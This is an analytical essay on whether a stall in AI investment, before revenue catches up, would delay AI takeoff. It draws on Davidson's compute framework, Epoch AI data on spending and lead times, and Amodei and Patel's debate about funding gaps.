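# What happens to AI takeoff if investment stalls before AI pays for itself

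## How spending enters forecasts of AI takeoff

AI companies buy more computing power every year, and AI revenue covers only part of the cost. Most forecasts of advanced AI extend this rise in spending until AI can do nearly all cognitive work. What happens if investment falls sooner, when AI is already useful but has not yet transformed the economy?

*What happens if we have another AI winter*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, addresses a similar question about physical limits. It cites estimates that by 2030 companies could train a model using about 10,000 times the computing power used to train OpenAI's GPT-4. Using much more than that would take hundreds of billions of dollars for a single model and over 40% of US electricity. Companies could run short of money well before they reach any of those limits.

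*Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) used the term transformative AI for systems that would bring about a change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from economically important to able to do nearly all cognitive work. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) defines it as starting when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ending when AI could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that automating the task would be profitable and that organizations could rearrange their work for it within a year. AI at the starting point could add roughly $10 trillion a year to world output if businesses used it wherever doing so was profitable. Davidson calls the 20% threshold fairly arbitrary.

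Davidson then treats the length of takeoff as a distance divided by a speed. The distance is the extra effective compute developers need to get from the start of takeoff to the end. Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, so an algorithm that does the same job with half the computing power doubles effective compute. Davidson's best guess for the distance is four orders of magnitude, or a factor of 10,000, though he finds anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible. Spending affects the speed, which is how fast effective compute grows.

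### The growth identity

In Davidson's framework three quantities multiply to give the effective compute behind the largest training run, which is the process that produces a new model. They are algorithmic efficiency, computing power per dollar, and dollars spent. Since the quantities multiply, their growth rates add, as long as one measures growth on a logarithmic scale such as orders of magnitude per year:

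growth of effective compute = growth of algorithmic efficiency + growth of computing power per dollar + growth of dollars spent

The research group Epoch AI, which measures trends in the field, has an example of each term.

- Algorithmic efficiency: gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, does much better than the older GPT-3 on a standard exam-style test after the same amount of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.
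- Computing power per dollar: in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49% more performance each year.
- Dollars spent: Anthropic's outlay on computing went from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, by the count in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026).

Putting Epoch AI's estimates into the identity gives a rough idea of how much each term contributes.

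| Term | Growth per year | Orders of magnitude per year |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency | about 10× (80% interval 2× to 50×) | 1.0 (0.3 to 1.7) |
| Computing power per dollar | 1.49× | 0.17 |
| Dollars spent on training | 3.5× | 0.54 |
| Effective compute | about 52× | 1.7 |

The two lower terms multiply to about 5.2, close to the fivefold yearly growth in training compute that Epoch AI has measured since 2020, though Epoch's chip figure covers only the years since 2023. On these numbers, rising spending accounts for about a third of the growth in effective compute. The share is over half if algorithms improve at the slow end of the interval and a little over a fifth if they improve at the fast end. Much of the disagreement about what a stall would do reflects uncertainty about this share.

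Adding the terms also makes them look more independent than they are. Researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which use chips, and some algorithms give their full benefit only at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at a small training scale and 26 times as efficient at thirty times that scale. The paper extrapolates that most of the algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023 came from two changes whose benefits grow with scale. If that is right, a company that stops scaling up also loses some of the growth listed under algorithms in the table, and spending matters more than its one-third share suggests.

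However, Epoch AI points out in a February 2026 essay that this extrapolation runs about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. It also notes that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and suggests that better training data is the more likely cause. So spending and algorithmic progress are linked, but how strongly is unknown.

### Slower growth, a plateau and a cut

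An investment stall can take three forms, each with a different effect on the last term of the identity. If spending grows by 1.5× a year instead of 3.5×, the term falls from 0.54 to 0.18. If spending plateaus, the term is zero. If companies halve their spending within a year, it is −0.30 for that year. Even then, effective compute would keep growing as long as the other two terms didn't fall much.

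Slower growth is the mildest form of stall, and it has already happened. Epoch AI's figures show that the computing power of newly sold AI chips grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses OpenAI's computing expenditure from 2018 to 2025, and the company's own projections to 2030, to estimate how much a slowdown would delay AI in reaching a given time horizon. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

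A plateau in a company's budget may not affect its models immediately, because the largest training run uses only a fraction of the company's chips, and the company can raise that fraction. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* forecast that leading labs could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another year or two this way, even as growth in their total computing power slowed. This stops working once training uses all the chips that can be spared from research and from serving paying customers.

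A cut in yearly chip purchases doesn't necessarily shrink the compute stock, which is everything bought earlier that still works. The world's stock tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, so if buyers had halved their purchases the next year, the stock would still have grown by about a third.

Training also builds on earlier work, which the identity represents poorly. Several takeoff models multiply all the training compute ever used by the efficiency of today's algorithms. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains why this makes a tenfold cut in compute hard to represent. Dividing the accumulated total by ten overstates the damage, because the company still has its best AI model and can go on improving it. Leaving the total unchanged understates the damage, because the calculation then applies each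 new algorithm to computing done years before anyone invented it. The post proposes crediting a new algorithm only with the training that happens after its discovery.

A fall in share prices does not directly reduce a company's ability to buy chips. When its shares lose half their value, its shareholders are poorer, but the company has as much cash as before. The fall can reduce investment indirectly, because a company that sells new shares to pay for chips raises less when the price is low, and its lenders may become more cautious. In a discussion on his newsletter, the writer Benjamin Todd agreed that a large and lasting decline in investment would slow AI a lot, but added that stocks could crash without investment falling much.

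### Why costs come before revenue

A company pays for chips and buildings before it trains a model, which can take months. After the model is released, customers still have to find uses for it. Larger projects take longer to go from planning to deployment. Epoch AI put this lead time at about half a year for a purchase of tens of thousands of chips, one to two years for a new data center, and four to five years for a new cutting-edge chip factory. Each tenfold increase in scale adds roughly a year. Investors who want to see returns from one step before they pay for the next therefore have to wait longer each time.

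In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the risk of buying computing power ahead of revenue. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $10 billion a year and had been growing tenfold a year. If that continued, it would reach $1 trillion at the end of 2027, and the company would have to order enough computing power for that level of business a year or two ahead. But if it ordered $1 trillion a year of computing and revenue came to $800 billion, Amodei said, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. He buys less computing than his forecast of AI progress would justify because he is more confident in the technology than in when customers will pay for it.

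Customers can be slow to benefit from AI. In a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, 40% reported that AI had cut their costs by less than 10%, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company had committed itself to at least $475 billion of future cloud computing, while many of its customers could reduce their use or quit with little or no notice. An earlier draft of the prospectus listed $518 billion of commitments, and Dina (2026) reported in *'We must pay Google the difference'* that Anthropic could not cancel about 80% of that sum or owed it regardless of use. Contracts like these delay a stall in investment because a lab whose revenue disappoints has to keep paying for a while, so the shortfall appears in its finances before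 it appears in orders for chips.

The funding gap is the part of AI spending that current AI revenue does not cover. Amodei gave Patel a simplified example. A model costs $1 billion to train. The next year it brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, so the model by itself makes a profit of $2 billion over the two years. But in that second year the company also spends $10 billion training its successor. This brings the year's costs to $11 billion, $7 billion more than its revenue, and someone else must supply the difference.

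Hyperscalers are the few companies that build and run the largest data centers, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta. They can pay for AI with profits from their advertising, shopping and software businesses. Labs without such profits turn to outside investors. Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single round in May 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). Companies can also borrow. Broadcom, a chip company that leases equipment to Anthropic, sought $60 billion of debt to finance its chips, as Dina reported.

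A lab's profit-and-loss account is a poor measure of the gap. Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026, but its operations generated a net $6.6 billion in cash over the first nine months of the year, according to the research firm Sacra. Anthropic rents most of its computing power, so its suppliers provide much of the upfront money. The gap therefore has to be measured across the whole supply chain, from the lab to the owner of the data center building.

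In Amodei's example, the gap exists only because each model costs ten times as much as the last. If the successor also cost $1 billion, the company would make $2 billion that year. So if the gap caused spending to level off, the gap would then close. Amodei expects the industry's training costs to become roughly level eventually. Patel objected that a lab that stopped training better models would keep its margins for only about two months before rivals took its customers. This objection is strong if one lab stops alone, but weaker if every lab runs short of money at once.

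### Capabilities and returns

All of this could happen even if AI itself meets expectations. Davidson distinguishes between a takeoff in capabilities, or what AI could do, and a takeoff in impact, or what it actually changes. He expects impact generally to come more slowly because people take time to deploy new systems. Even if a system has transformative capabilities and a large impact, the company that built it may earn too little to cover its costs.

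Amodei thought that AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a data center" might be one or two years away, and that trillions of dollars of revenue could follow a year or two later, or perhaps as many as five. He said that if such an AI helped cure diseases, drug companies and patients would get some of the gain. Competition also reduces the AI developer's share. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls by a factor of five to ten each year, so a company that sold only last year's capabilities would need five to ten times the volume to earn the same revenue. Lower prices increase use, but not necessarily by that much.

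Patel did not accept that revenue could lag far behind AI capability. He said that if he had a country of geniuses, he would gladly buy $5 trillion of computing power to run it, and that if established companies had no use for the geniuses, they could start their own. Amodei answered that work such as clinical trials would go much faster than before but still take time, and that a lab whose timing is off by a year can go bankrupt. Their argument is about AI that can already do everything a human expert can. Patel's reply is much weaker for the less capable systems that would exist during a stall, because customers would still have to reorganize their work to use them.

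There are three main views of what a stall would do. The first, argued by a contributor to the online discussion *Finance and AI Timelines*, is that a funding gap would delay advanced AI by years, because growth funded by revenue is much slower than growth funded by investors. The second is that AI will keep improving steadily enough for investors to cover the gap until revenue catches up. The third is that even a market crash would do little to change when advanced AI arrives, since share prices can fall a long way while spending on computing power continues.

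## The case that a funding gap would delay advanced AI by years

The argument for a long delay starts with how fast computing costs are rising. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, triple what it spent in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If spending kept tripling each year, OpenAI would need $150 billion in 2027 and $450 billion in 2028. Customers are unlikely to cover costs that rise this fast, so investors and lenders have to provide the rest.

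Investors will keep funding an AI lab only while they expect a payoff, and each round puts more of their money at risk. At some point a recession, a bear market or a disappointing model makes them ask for profits. The lab can't raise its revenue quickly, so it cuts research and moves staff and chips to products that customers already want. AI then improves more slowly. If outside investors stay away, the lab's spending can grow only as fast as its revenue, and small differences in growth add up to years of delay. For example, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* estimates that, under OpenAI's own projection of slower growth in computing, AI would complete month-long tasks seven years later than the past trend suggests.

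Two steps in this argument are open to doubt. Investors may not lose patience, and selling products may not divert a lab from frontier research.

### A forecast that labs would have to turn to profit

*Finance and AI Timelines*, posted on LessWrong in April 2025, was partly a response to AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress. In that scenario, OpenAI's valuation roughly quadruples to $1 trillion within a year and data center investment reaches half a trillion dollars a year, on revenue of only $26 billion. The post concedes that investors might keep funding this, but argues that market prices pointed to a future in which AI is valuable but no more transformative than the search engine.

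Its first piece of evidence is the valuation of the chip designer Nvidia, then $2.5 trillion. That valuation makes sense only if demand for Nvidia's chips stays high and AI doesn't learn to design chips. A superhuman AI would not need Nvidia's engineers, though it might still need someone to manufacture chips.

The post also compares the valuations of three AI companies: OpenAI at $260 billion, Anthropic at $61.5 billion, and Safe Superintelligence, which has promised to sell nothing until it has built superintelligence, at $32 billion. If all three had a similar chance of building transformative AI, investors were paying roughly $32 billion for that chance, and most of OpenAI's valuation reflects something else. The post suggests this is a one-in-four chance of turning ChatGPT's users into profits like those of Facebook and Instagram.

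If transformative AI would be worth even $10 trillion to its owner, a $32 billion valuation corresponds to about a 0.3% chance of owning it. Investors who believed in AI 2027 would have paid far more. However, they may have expected governments, customers or competitors to take most of the gain. A private company's valuation also reflects only what the few investors in its latest funding round paid, so three such valuations are weak evidence. They suggest that investors were not betting on a takeoff, but investors betting on ordinary profits will also fund a lot of computing if those profits seem likely to come.

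The post forecast that AI companies would have to turn to making money within 12 to 18 months. It described two ways to do this. OpenAI could replace Google as a search engine and sell advertising, which would be easier but give it little reason to invest in agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. Or labs could sell to businesses, which would take many salespeople and a lot of work fitting AI into existing organizations. Engineers would then be building customer service chatbots instead of a superhuman programmer. Either business might eventually pay for the data centers needed for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially any cognitive work a person can, but much more slowly than venture capital would.

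The 18 months ended in October 2026 without a general pullback in AI investment. AI capital spending was approaching $1 trillion a year by then, and Epoch AI found that OpenAI and Anthropic were increasing their computing power faster than the industry as a whole. If anything, Anthropic had too little computing power. Its paying customers were running into usage limits and outages in April, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026).

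OpenAI made something like the predicted turn two months after the deadline. In a December 2026 memo, Brockman made "time-discounted revenue" the company's main measure of success ahead of a stock market listing planned for 2027 (Constantin, *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*, 2026). The term usually means the present value of future revenue (Eastmoney, *OpenAI冲刺IPO前紧急变阵*, 2026). Brockman told staff to consider a project's effect on revenue before going ahead with it, and said most projects should aim at a shorter horizon, such as six months (RBC, *Bloomberg узнал о новом приоритете OpenAI перед IPO*, 2026).

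By then, OpenAI's sales growth had reportedly stalled (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*). The company also had an advertising business, as the post had expected. So the mechanism looks plausible for a lab whose sales disappoint shortly before it has to face public investors. But the memo ranks revenue above user growth, not above frontier research. A six-month horizon may also hurt long research projects, but it is too early to tell.

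The post was less accurate about what would sell. It assumed that building a superhuman AI researcher would earn nothing until AGI arrived, so investors would dislike such work. But according to Epoch AI, demand for the best models grew explosively in 2026, particularly for coding and agents. Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that coding models were also speeding up their makers' own work by perhaps 15 to 20%, up from 5% six months earlier. A lab that needs revenue therefore has good reason to keep improving systems that accelerate AI research. This weakens the claim that commercial pressure slows progress, although that incentive doesn't help a lab that can no longer afford chips.

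### What the commenters objected to

One commenter on the post doubted that OpenAI's investors could make it change course. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had already defeated a board that tried to remove him, and spending was rising so fast that the money might run out before investors could organize. The commenter also couldn't see how OpenAI might raise revenue beyond what it was already doing. The main way to improve profits would be to cut research, much of which is computing, and a company planning to own its data centers might not be able to change direction quickly. OpenAI also owed Microsoft 20% of its revenue and was taking on tens of billions of dollars of debt. The commenter thought OpenAI was unlikely ever to make a profit, a gloomier conclusion than the post's.

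Amodei's description of the business suggests that labs can switch chips between research and customers more easily than this. In his simplified example, a lab spends $100 billion a year on computing. It uses half for research and half to serve customers, who pay $150 billion, so the lab makes a profit of $50 billion. The lab has to choose the total amount of computing in advance, and demand then determines the split. If demand is lower than expected, more of the chips go to research, so the lab trains stronger models but loses money. Higher demand raises profits and leaves fewer chips for research.

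A year of disappointing revenue could speed up a lab's research at first. The harm comes when the lab has less money for its next order of computing power. Since data centers take a year or two to build, progress might not slow until well after the financial trouble starts.

Another commenter pointed out that Google, which funds AI from its other profits, had recently reached the front of the field with Gemini 2.5. A bear market might put venture-funded labs out of business while frontier AI development continued at the technology giants. Microsoft and Amazon could support OpenAI and Anthropic, and the US and Chinese governments might pay to avoid losing a race. The commenter also doubted that money would change the final outcome much, because a world that already had o3, OpenAI's reasoning model at the time, seemed only a few steps from superintelligence.

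The technology giants were better able to rescue an AI lab in 2025 than they are now. By mid-2026, capital spending was taking up most of their operating profits. In June, Epoch AI projected that capital spending at five of the largest companies would exceed their cash from operations during the third quarter (listed in its *AI data centers*). The giants could still rescue a lab, but only by borrowing more or cutting other spending.

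### Whether investors have reason to lose patience

In *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina* (2025), the venture investor David Cahn argued that "nothing short of AGI" could justify the investments that companies were proposing for the next decade. The companies were discussing data centers that would draw 100 or even 250 gigawatts, where one gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear power plant. Cahn thought Microsoft and Amazon were mainly trying to get customers to adopt existing AI, while Oracle, Meta and the cloud company CoreWeave were making investments that only made sense as bets on AGI.

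Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put the cost of building a gigawatt of capacity at up to $50 billion, according to The Information, so 100 gigawatts could cost $5 trillion. Amodei puts the yearly cost at $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt. Covering that for 100 gigawatts would take at least $1 trillion to $1.5 trillion of revenue a year, well over ten times what OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning in the first half of 2026.

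A commenter on Cahn's essay thought that useful but limited AI could produce gains on this scale. The world economy produces about $110 trillion a year and pays about $55 trillion in wages. If AI agents raised output by 3% and saved 1% of wages, the gain would be nearly $4 trillion a year. To pay for 100 gigawatts, AI suppliers would have to collect between a quarter and two-fifths of that gain. That is a large share in a competitive market, but it doesn't require AGI. For 250 gigawatts, they would need at least two-thirds and possibly nearly all of it, so Cahn's claim is much more persuasive for the largest plans.

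Cahn also argued that the chance of AGI implied by spending was rising while the chance implied by scientific opinion was falling. For the fall, he cited signs that larger training clusters were producing smaller improvements, and several prominent researchers' decisions to move their forecasts later. His evidence about models looks weaker now because they kept improving through 2025 and 2026. His question about how long financial markets would pay for computing with unpredictable returns still applies.

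He suspected that the spending boom could delay AGI. Labs were hiring people who would otherwise have done PhDs to work on one popular approach with a horizon of one to three years. If AGI needs an idea from outside that approach, a stall would free some researchers to look for it. This would offset part of the delay, though they would have less computing power to test their ideas.

A lab may also hold back without any pressure from investors. When Amodei warned about bankruptcy (also covered in Fortune, 2026), he imagined revenue falling a fifth short of $1 trillion, but the shortfall could be far larger. If Anthropic's revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, it would be $250 billion at the end of 2027. If tenfold growth came a year late, it would be $100 billion. A lab that had ordered $1 trillion of computing a year could then pay for only a quarter or a tenth of it. The commitment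 would also run for several years, so Amodei put its total at $5 trillion.

A lab that expected AGI a year too early would face the same danger. Patel replied that a lab might have to take the risk if a competitor was buying $1 trillion of computing. Amodei answered that the competitor might go bankrupt first. He also expects diminishing returns, because a model's quality rises roughly with the logarithm of the computing behind it. Tripling a $300 billion budget would therefore triple the possible loss for a limited improvement in the model.

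This caution could slow spending even if everyone involved believed AGI was close. But Amodei did not predict it would slow the industry much. He guessed that companies would build 10 to 15 gigawatts in 2026, and that the figure would roughly triple each year to about 300 gigawatts in 2029. By then the industry would be spending several trillion dollars a year.

The best evidence that investors are still patient comes from Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Anthropic announced a $50 billion building plan in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. Epoch AI identified nearly $50 billion of loans for the plan, many of them arranged before revenue jumped in 2026, so those lenders hadn't waited for proof of demand. Epoch AI concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth in computing.

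Lenders did want protection, however. A separate company borrowed $34.5 billion to buy chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of that debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Lenders charged 5.75% on the largest protected portion and 8.5% on the unprotected $4.5 billion, which would also be repaid last. Google gave similar support to loans for the buildings. Broadcom and Google benefit from selling AI equipment, so a downturn that made Anthropic miss payments could weaken both companies too.

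Smaller companies may already find it harder to raise money. The Information described capital as the main bottleneck in an article on a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, which rent out AI chips. Capital could be the main bottleneck for these companies even if a leading lab with powerful suppliers can borrow easily.

### "This decade or bust"

Some argue that if investment stops growing, advanced AI could be delayed for a very long time, because the current growth in spending can't be repeated.

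In *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) summed up this view as "this decade or bust". He had once thought it arbitrary to expect AGI in this decade more than in any other. He changed his mind because nobody knows how much effective compute AGI needs, and effective compute is growing through the range of possible amounts unusually fast. He expected it to grow by about five orders of magnitude in four years and over ten in the decade. Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips, gave only 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude per decade even at its best.

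Aschenbrenner thinks all three sources of growth will weaken after the early 2030s:

- Companies could be spending $100 billion to $1 trillion on a single training cluster by the end of the decade. He thinks they can't go much higher, since this would already be a noticeable share of the whole economy.
- Chip designers have made fast gains by specializing their chips for AI, and they can do most of that only once.
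- Algorithms have improved as money and talented people moved into the field. That influx has to slow once most of the suitable people already work on AI. He considers this the most uncertain of the three.

Growth in spending would slow the most. If spending grows 3.5 times a year, it rises tenfold in less than two years. If it could grow only as fast as an economy expanding by 2% a year, the same rise would take 116 years. So AGI may be a long way off if it doesn't arrive during the fast phase. Aschenbrenner put the single most likely year for AGI late in this decade.

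The researcher Carl Shulman had made much the same case on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2023. He called the rapid movement of resources into AI "a one-time thing." In his account, companies decide at each stage whether the next one is worth its cost, based on its risk and the revenue it might add. He was sure they would spend $1 billion on a training run and thought they might spend $100 billion if bigger models kept opening up new uses. A $1 trillion run would need new chip factories. If software progress then stalled and the field ran out of researchers to recruit, further progress would have to wait for the economy and population to grow. Shulman thought the available resources would probably be enough to reach advanced AI, so he put much of his probability on its arrival within the following ten years.

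Both men were describing a limit on what society can afford, not predicting a funding gap, and investors could stop well before that limit. If the world has already devoted as much of its economy to AI as it can, more money has to come from general economic growth, and the next tenfold increase could take generations. If investors stop at $100 billion clusters because revenue is late, the next tenfold increase remains affordable, and labs can resume once customers pay more. The funding gap would then delay advanced AI by years, but wouldn't cause the much longer slowdown that Aschenbrenner describes. The limit can also rise. Shulman noted that the world pays $50 trillion to $70 trillion a year in wages, so AI that replaced much of that labor could support far higher spending.

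In May 2026, Epoch AI described how the fast phase of AI development might end. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15 to 20% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, and they could outpace the world's growth by taking a larger share. If they began with 20% and quadrupled their computing power each year while the world's tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, they could keep quadrupling only if the industry more than doubled its capital spending each year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, annual doubling would bring spending to $8 trillion in 2030, about 7% of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks such growth is feasible only if AI has begun to speed up the whole economy, but it does not expect progress to stop abruptly if spending levels off.

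### A slowdown without a crash

Growth could also slow without a crash or a looming limit, because investors wait for results. Epoch AI observed in a 2025 essay on lead times that enormous immediate investment in AI is optimal in some economic models. In one of them, GATE, the optimal amount is $25 trillion. Real investors don't do this, because a thousandfold expansion would be ruinous if the returns were disappointing. When Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in 2024, investors and chip manufacturers didn't take the figure seriously.

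Epoch AI expects investors to expand perhaps tenfold at a time and check the returns at each stage. Larger stages have longer lead times because their requirements differ.

| What the lab needs | Investment in computing | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| A new data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
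| A very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Lead time rises from almost nothing at $30 million to four or five years at $300 billion. That range spans four tenfold steps, hence the rule of about one extra year per step.

Epoch AI applies the rule to OpenAI. It values OpenAI's compute stock at $15 billion and says the stock is growing 2.2-fold a year. On that trend, the stock would reach $1 trillion around 2030. Epoch AI says longer lead times would delay this until around 2035.

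The five-year difference is larger than the rule seems to imply. Growing from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes about 1.8 tenfold steps, so applying the rule once, at a year per step, gives a delay of about 1.8 years. Epoch AI says the delays accumulate because each stage has to wait for the one before it. The total depends on how often investors stop to check.

If investors check after every 2.2-fold increase, each increase adds about a third of a year to the lead time, because three of them make roughly one tenfold increase, which adds about a year. The first stage then takes 0.34 years longer than it would have, the second 0.68, and the fifth 1.7. The five delays total about five years, which reproduces Epoch AI's date. The total is much smaller if investors check only after each tenfold increase.

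| How delays work | Total delay | Stock reaches $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| No extra lead time | none | around 2030 |
| One year per tenfold step, added once | 1.8 years | around 2032 |
| Investors wait after each tenfold step | about 2.6 years | around 2033 |
| Investors wait after each 2.2-fold step | about 5 years | around 2035 |

The forecast depends heavily on whether a company starts one project before the previous one has paid off. If it does, a longer lead time delays deliveries but doesn't permanently reduce growth. Lenders for Anthropic's data centers, for example, committed money before they knew how much revenue the existing ones would bring in.

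Epoch AI gives several reasons why the effect could be smaller. Better benchmarks might let investors estimate returns before a product is on sale. Companies can apply for permits before they have funding, and a determined government could pay to speed up construction. xAI built its first Colossus data center in 122 days, though a project of that size would normally take one to two years. The essay's main rule adds twelve months per tenfold step, but it also treats four months as plausible and compares this with eight. If investors wait after each 2.2-fold increase, eight months per tenfold step would reduce the delay to about three and a half years, and four months would reduce it to less than two.

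The delay could also be longer than forecast if, for example, the industry can't train enough construction workers. Overall, Epoch AI judged that companies could not shorten lead times enough to avoid a slowdown.

### How fast companies were building in 2026

Construction has been somewhat faster than the table suggests. The largest data centers now go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI. GlobeSt (2026) gave a range of just over a year to about 3.6 years for the gigawatt-scale sites that Epoch AI tracks. Five sites of at least a gigawatt were due to start operating in 2026, and xAI was trying to bring Colossus 2 to that size in 12 months, as Quartz (2026) reported.

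These figures leave out part of the lead time. Epoch AI measures from the point when satellite images or local permits show that construction has begun. Before that, a company has to find land and electricity, and after construction it still has to train a model and sell it. A two-year construction period may therefore be consistent with a lead time of three years.

The 2025 essay predicted Meta's Hyperion data center for late 2029 or 2030. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that by January 2028 it would have computing power equal to 3.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, more than twice what OpenAI was using in total at the end of 2025. Spending has also grown faster than the essay's trend. OpenAI's computing bill was about $16 billion in 2025. At the essay's growth rate of 2.2 times a year, it would have reached $35 billion in 2026, but Brockman announced $50 billion.

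Cahn (2025) expected more trouble with construction. In December 2025, *AI in 2026* predicted a "Year of Delays" because suppliers had not expanded enough. TSMC, which makes most advanced AI chips, had increased its revenue by 50% since 2022 but its capital spending by only 10%. Generators, cooling equipment and skilled workers might also run short. Supply did tighten, and by May 2026 the price of renting AI chips had risen by about 30%. But rising prices mean buyers had money and couldn't get enough chips, which is the opposite of a funding gap.

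There are some signs that growth at the largest sites will slow. From August 2024 to June 2026, the record for computing power at a single data center doubled every seven months. That month, Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2 would set a record of 1.1 million H100 equivalents in July 2026, and that no site would be much larger until a Google site reached 2 million in October 2027. It projected that Hyperion would reach 3.7 million in January 2028, which implies a doubling time of about ten months since Colossus 2. At the earlier pace, the record would be about 6.5 million by then.

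Longer lead times would produce this pattern. But in the same projections, three other sites reached about a million H100 equivalents in October and November 2026, so the industry's total computing power could keep growing quickly while the record for a single site stayed the same.

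## The case that steady capability gains keep investment going

If investors check the results of each expansion before paying for the next, they will stop only when the results disappoint. According to the second view of a stall, disappointing results are unlikely. Before anyone builds AI that can do all cognitive work, someone will build AI that can do slightly less, and it will already be very valuable. Each generation of models earns money, which attracts funds for the next.

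Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, was the first to state this argument from continuity in full, in his 2018 post *Takeoff Speeds*. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he revisited older arguments by the economist Robin Hanson and added new ones. He argued that a worse version of something is easier to build than the finished thing, and that AI slightly weaker than AGI would have almost as much impact, so the economy should be changing rapidly before AGI arrives. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. At recent rates, doubling takes about 20 years, according to data in Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report*.

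Christiano was mainly arguing about how suddenly AI would transform the world, and he took heavy investment for granted, but one step in his argument is about when training an AI is worth the money. If someone can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would have been worth raising half as much to train one that could only transform it, because its owner would get six months of enormous profits. If this holds at every stage, developers never have to spend heavily for years on systems that earn nothing.

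Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, objected that a slightly worse version often earns very little. No company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and ended up with a tenth of Amazon's market value. Similarly, the chain reaction in a nuclear pile dies out if each neutron produces 0.999 new ones but grows if each produces 1.001. Christiano answers that AI developers aim for usefulness, so their progress should make AI more valuable. According to Astral Codex Ten, he still saw about a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff.

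*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues that if AI is a small part of the economy, it can grow smoothly and still have little effect on total output until it is almost transformative. Suppose AI produces 0.1% of world output and triples its production every year. After three years it would produce less than 3% of today's output, and after six years over 70%. This is a serious problem for anyone watching economic growth for signs of takeoff. It matters less for investment, because even 1% of world output is about $1.1 trillion a year, which would be a huge income for the AI industry.

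### What partial automation is worth

Davidson estimates that AI will be worth roughly $10 trillion a year at the start of takeoff, before it can do everything. That is about a fifth of the $50 trillion or so that the world's workers earned each year.

The full report also uses another method to estimate the gain in output. Workers who no longer had to do a fifth of their tasks could spend that time on the rest, so each remaining task would get 25% more labor. If companies added machines and buildings in proportion, output would rise by 25%, or about $20 trillion. The true figure could be half that, because many tasks are partly physical, or twice that, because AI might do its share of the work better than people did and in larger amounts.

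When Davidson wrote, the world was investing tens of billions of dollars a year in AI hardware and software, so the potential value was hundreds of times larger than the investment. He expected spending to rise quickly once investors noticed. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* describe the resulting loop, in which better AI automates more tasks and so has more economic impact, which attracts investment to pay for better AI.

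Companies have since used up much of that margin. AI capital spending was approaching $1 trillion a year in late 2026, so $10 trillion is only about ten times as much. AI suppliers also collect only part of the value they create. Davidson estimates that automating 1% of cognitive tasks adds about $0.5 trillion to yearly output. If suppliers kept a fifth of the gains, AI would have to automate 10% of tasks to bring them $1 trillion a year. If they kept a tenth, it would have to automate 20%. Tripling the spending would triple both percentages.

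### How far it is from 20% to 100%

The argument also depends on how long AI remains valuable but incomplete. Davidson's estimate of about four orders of magnitude between 20% and full automation has a wide range, from one to eight, because the evidence is indirect and points in different directions:

- **Earlier models.** OpenAI used about 300 times as much computing power to train GPT-3 as GPT-2. Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size would take AI from 20% of tasks to all of them. This suggests a gap of about five orders of magnitude.
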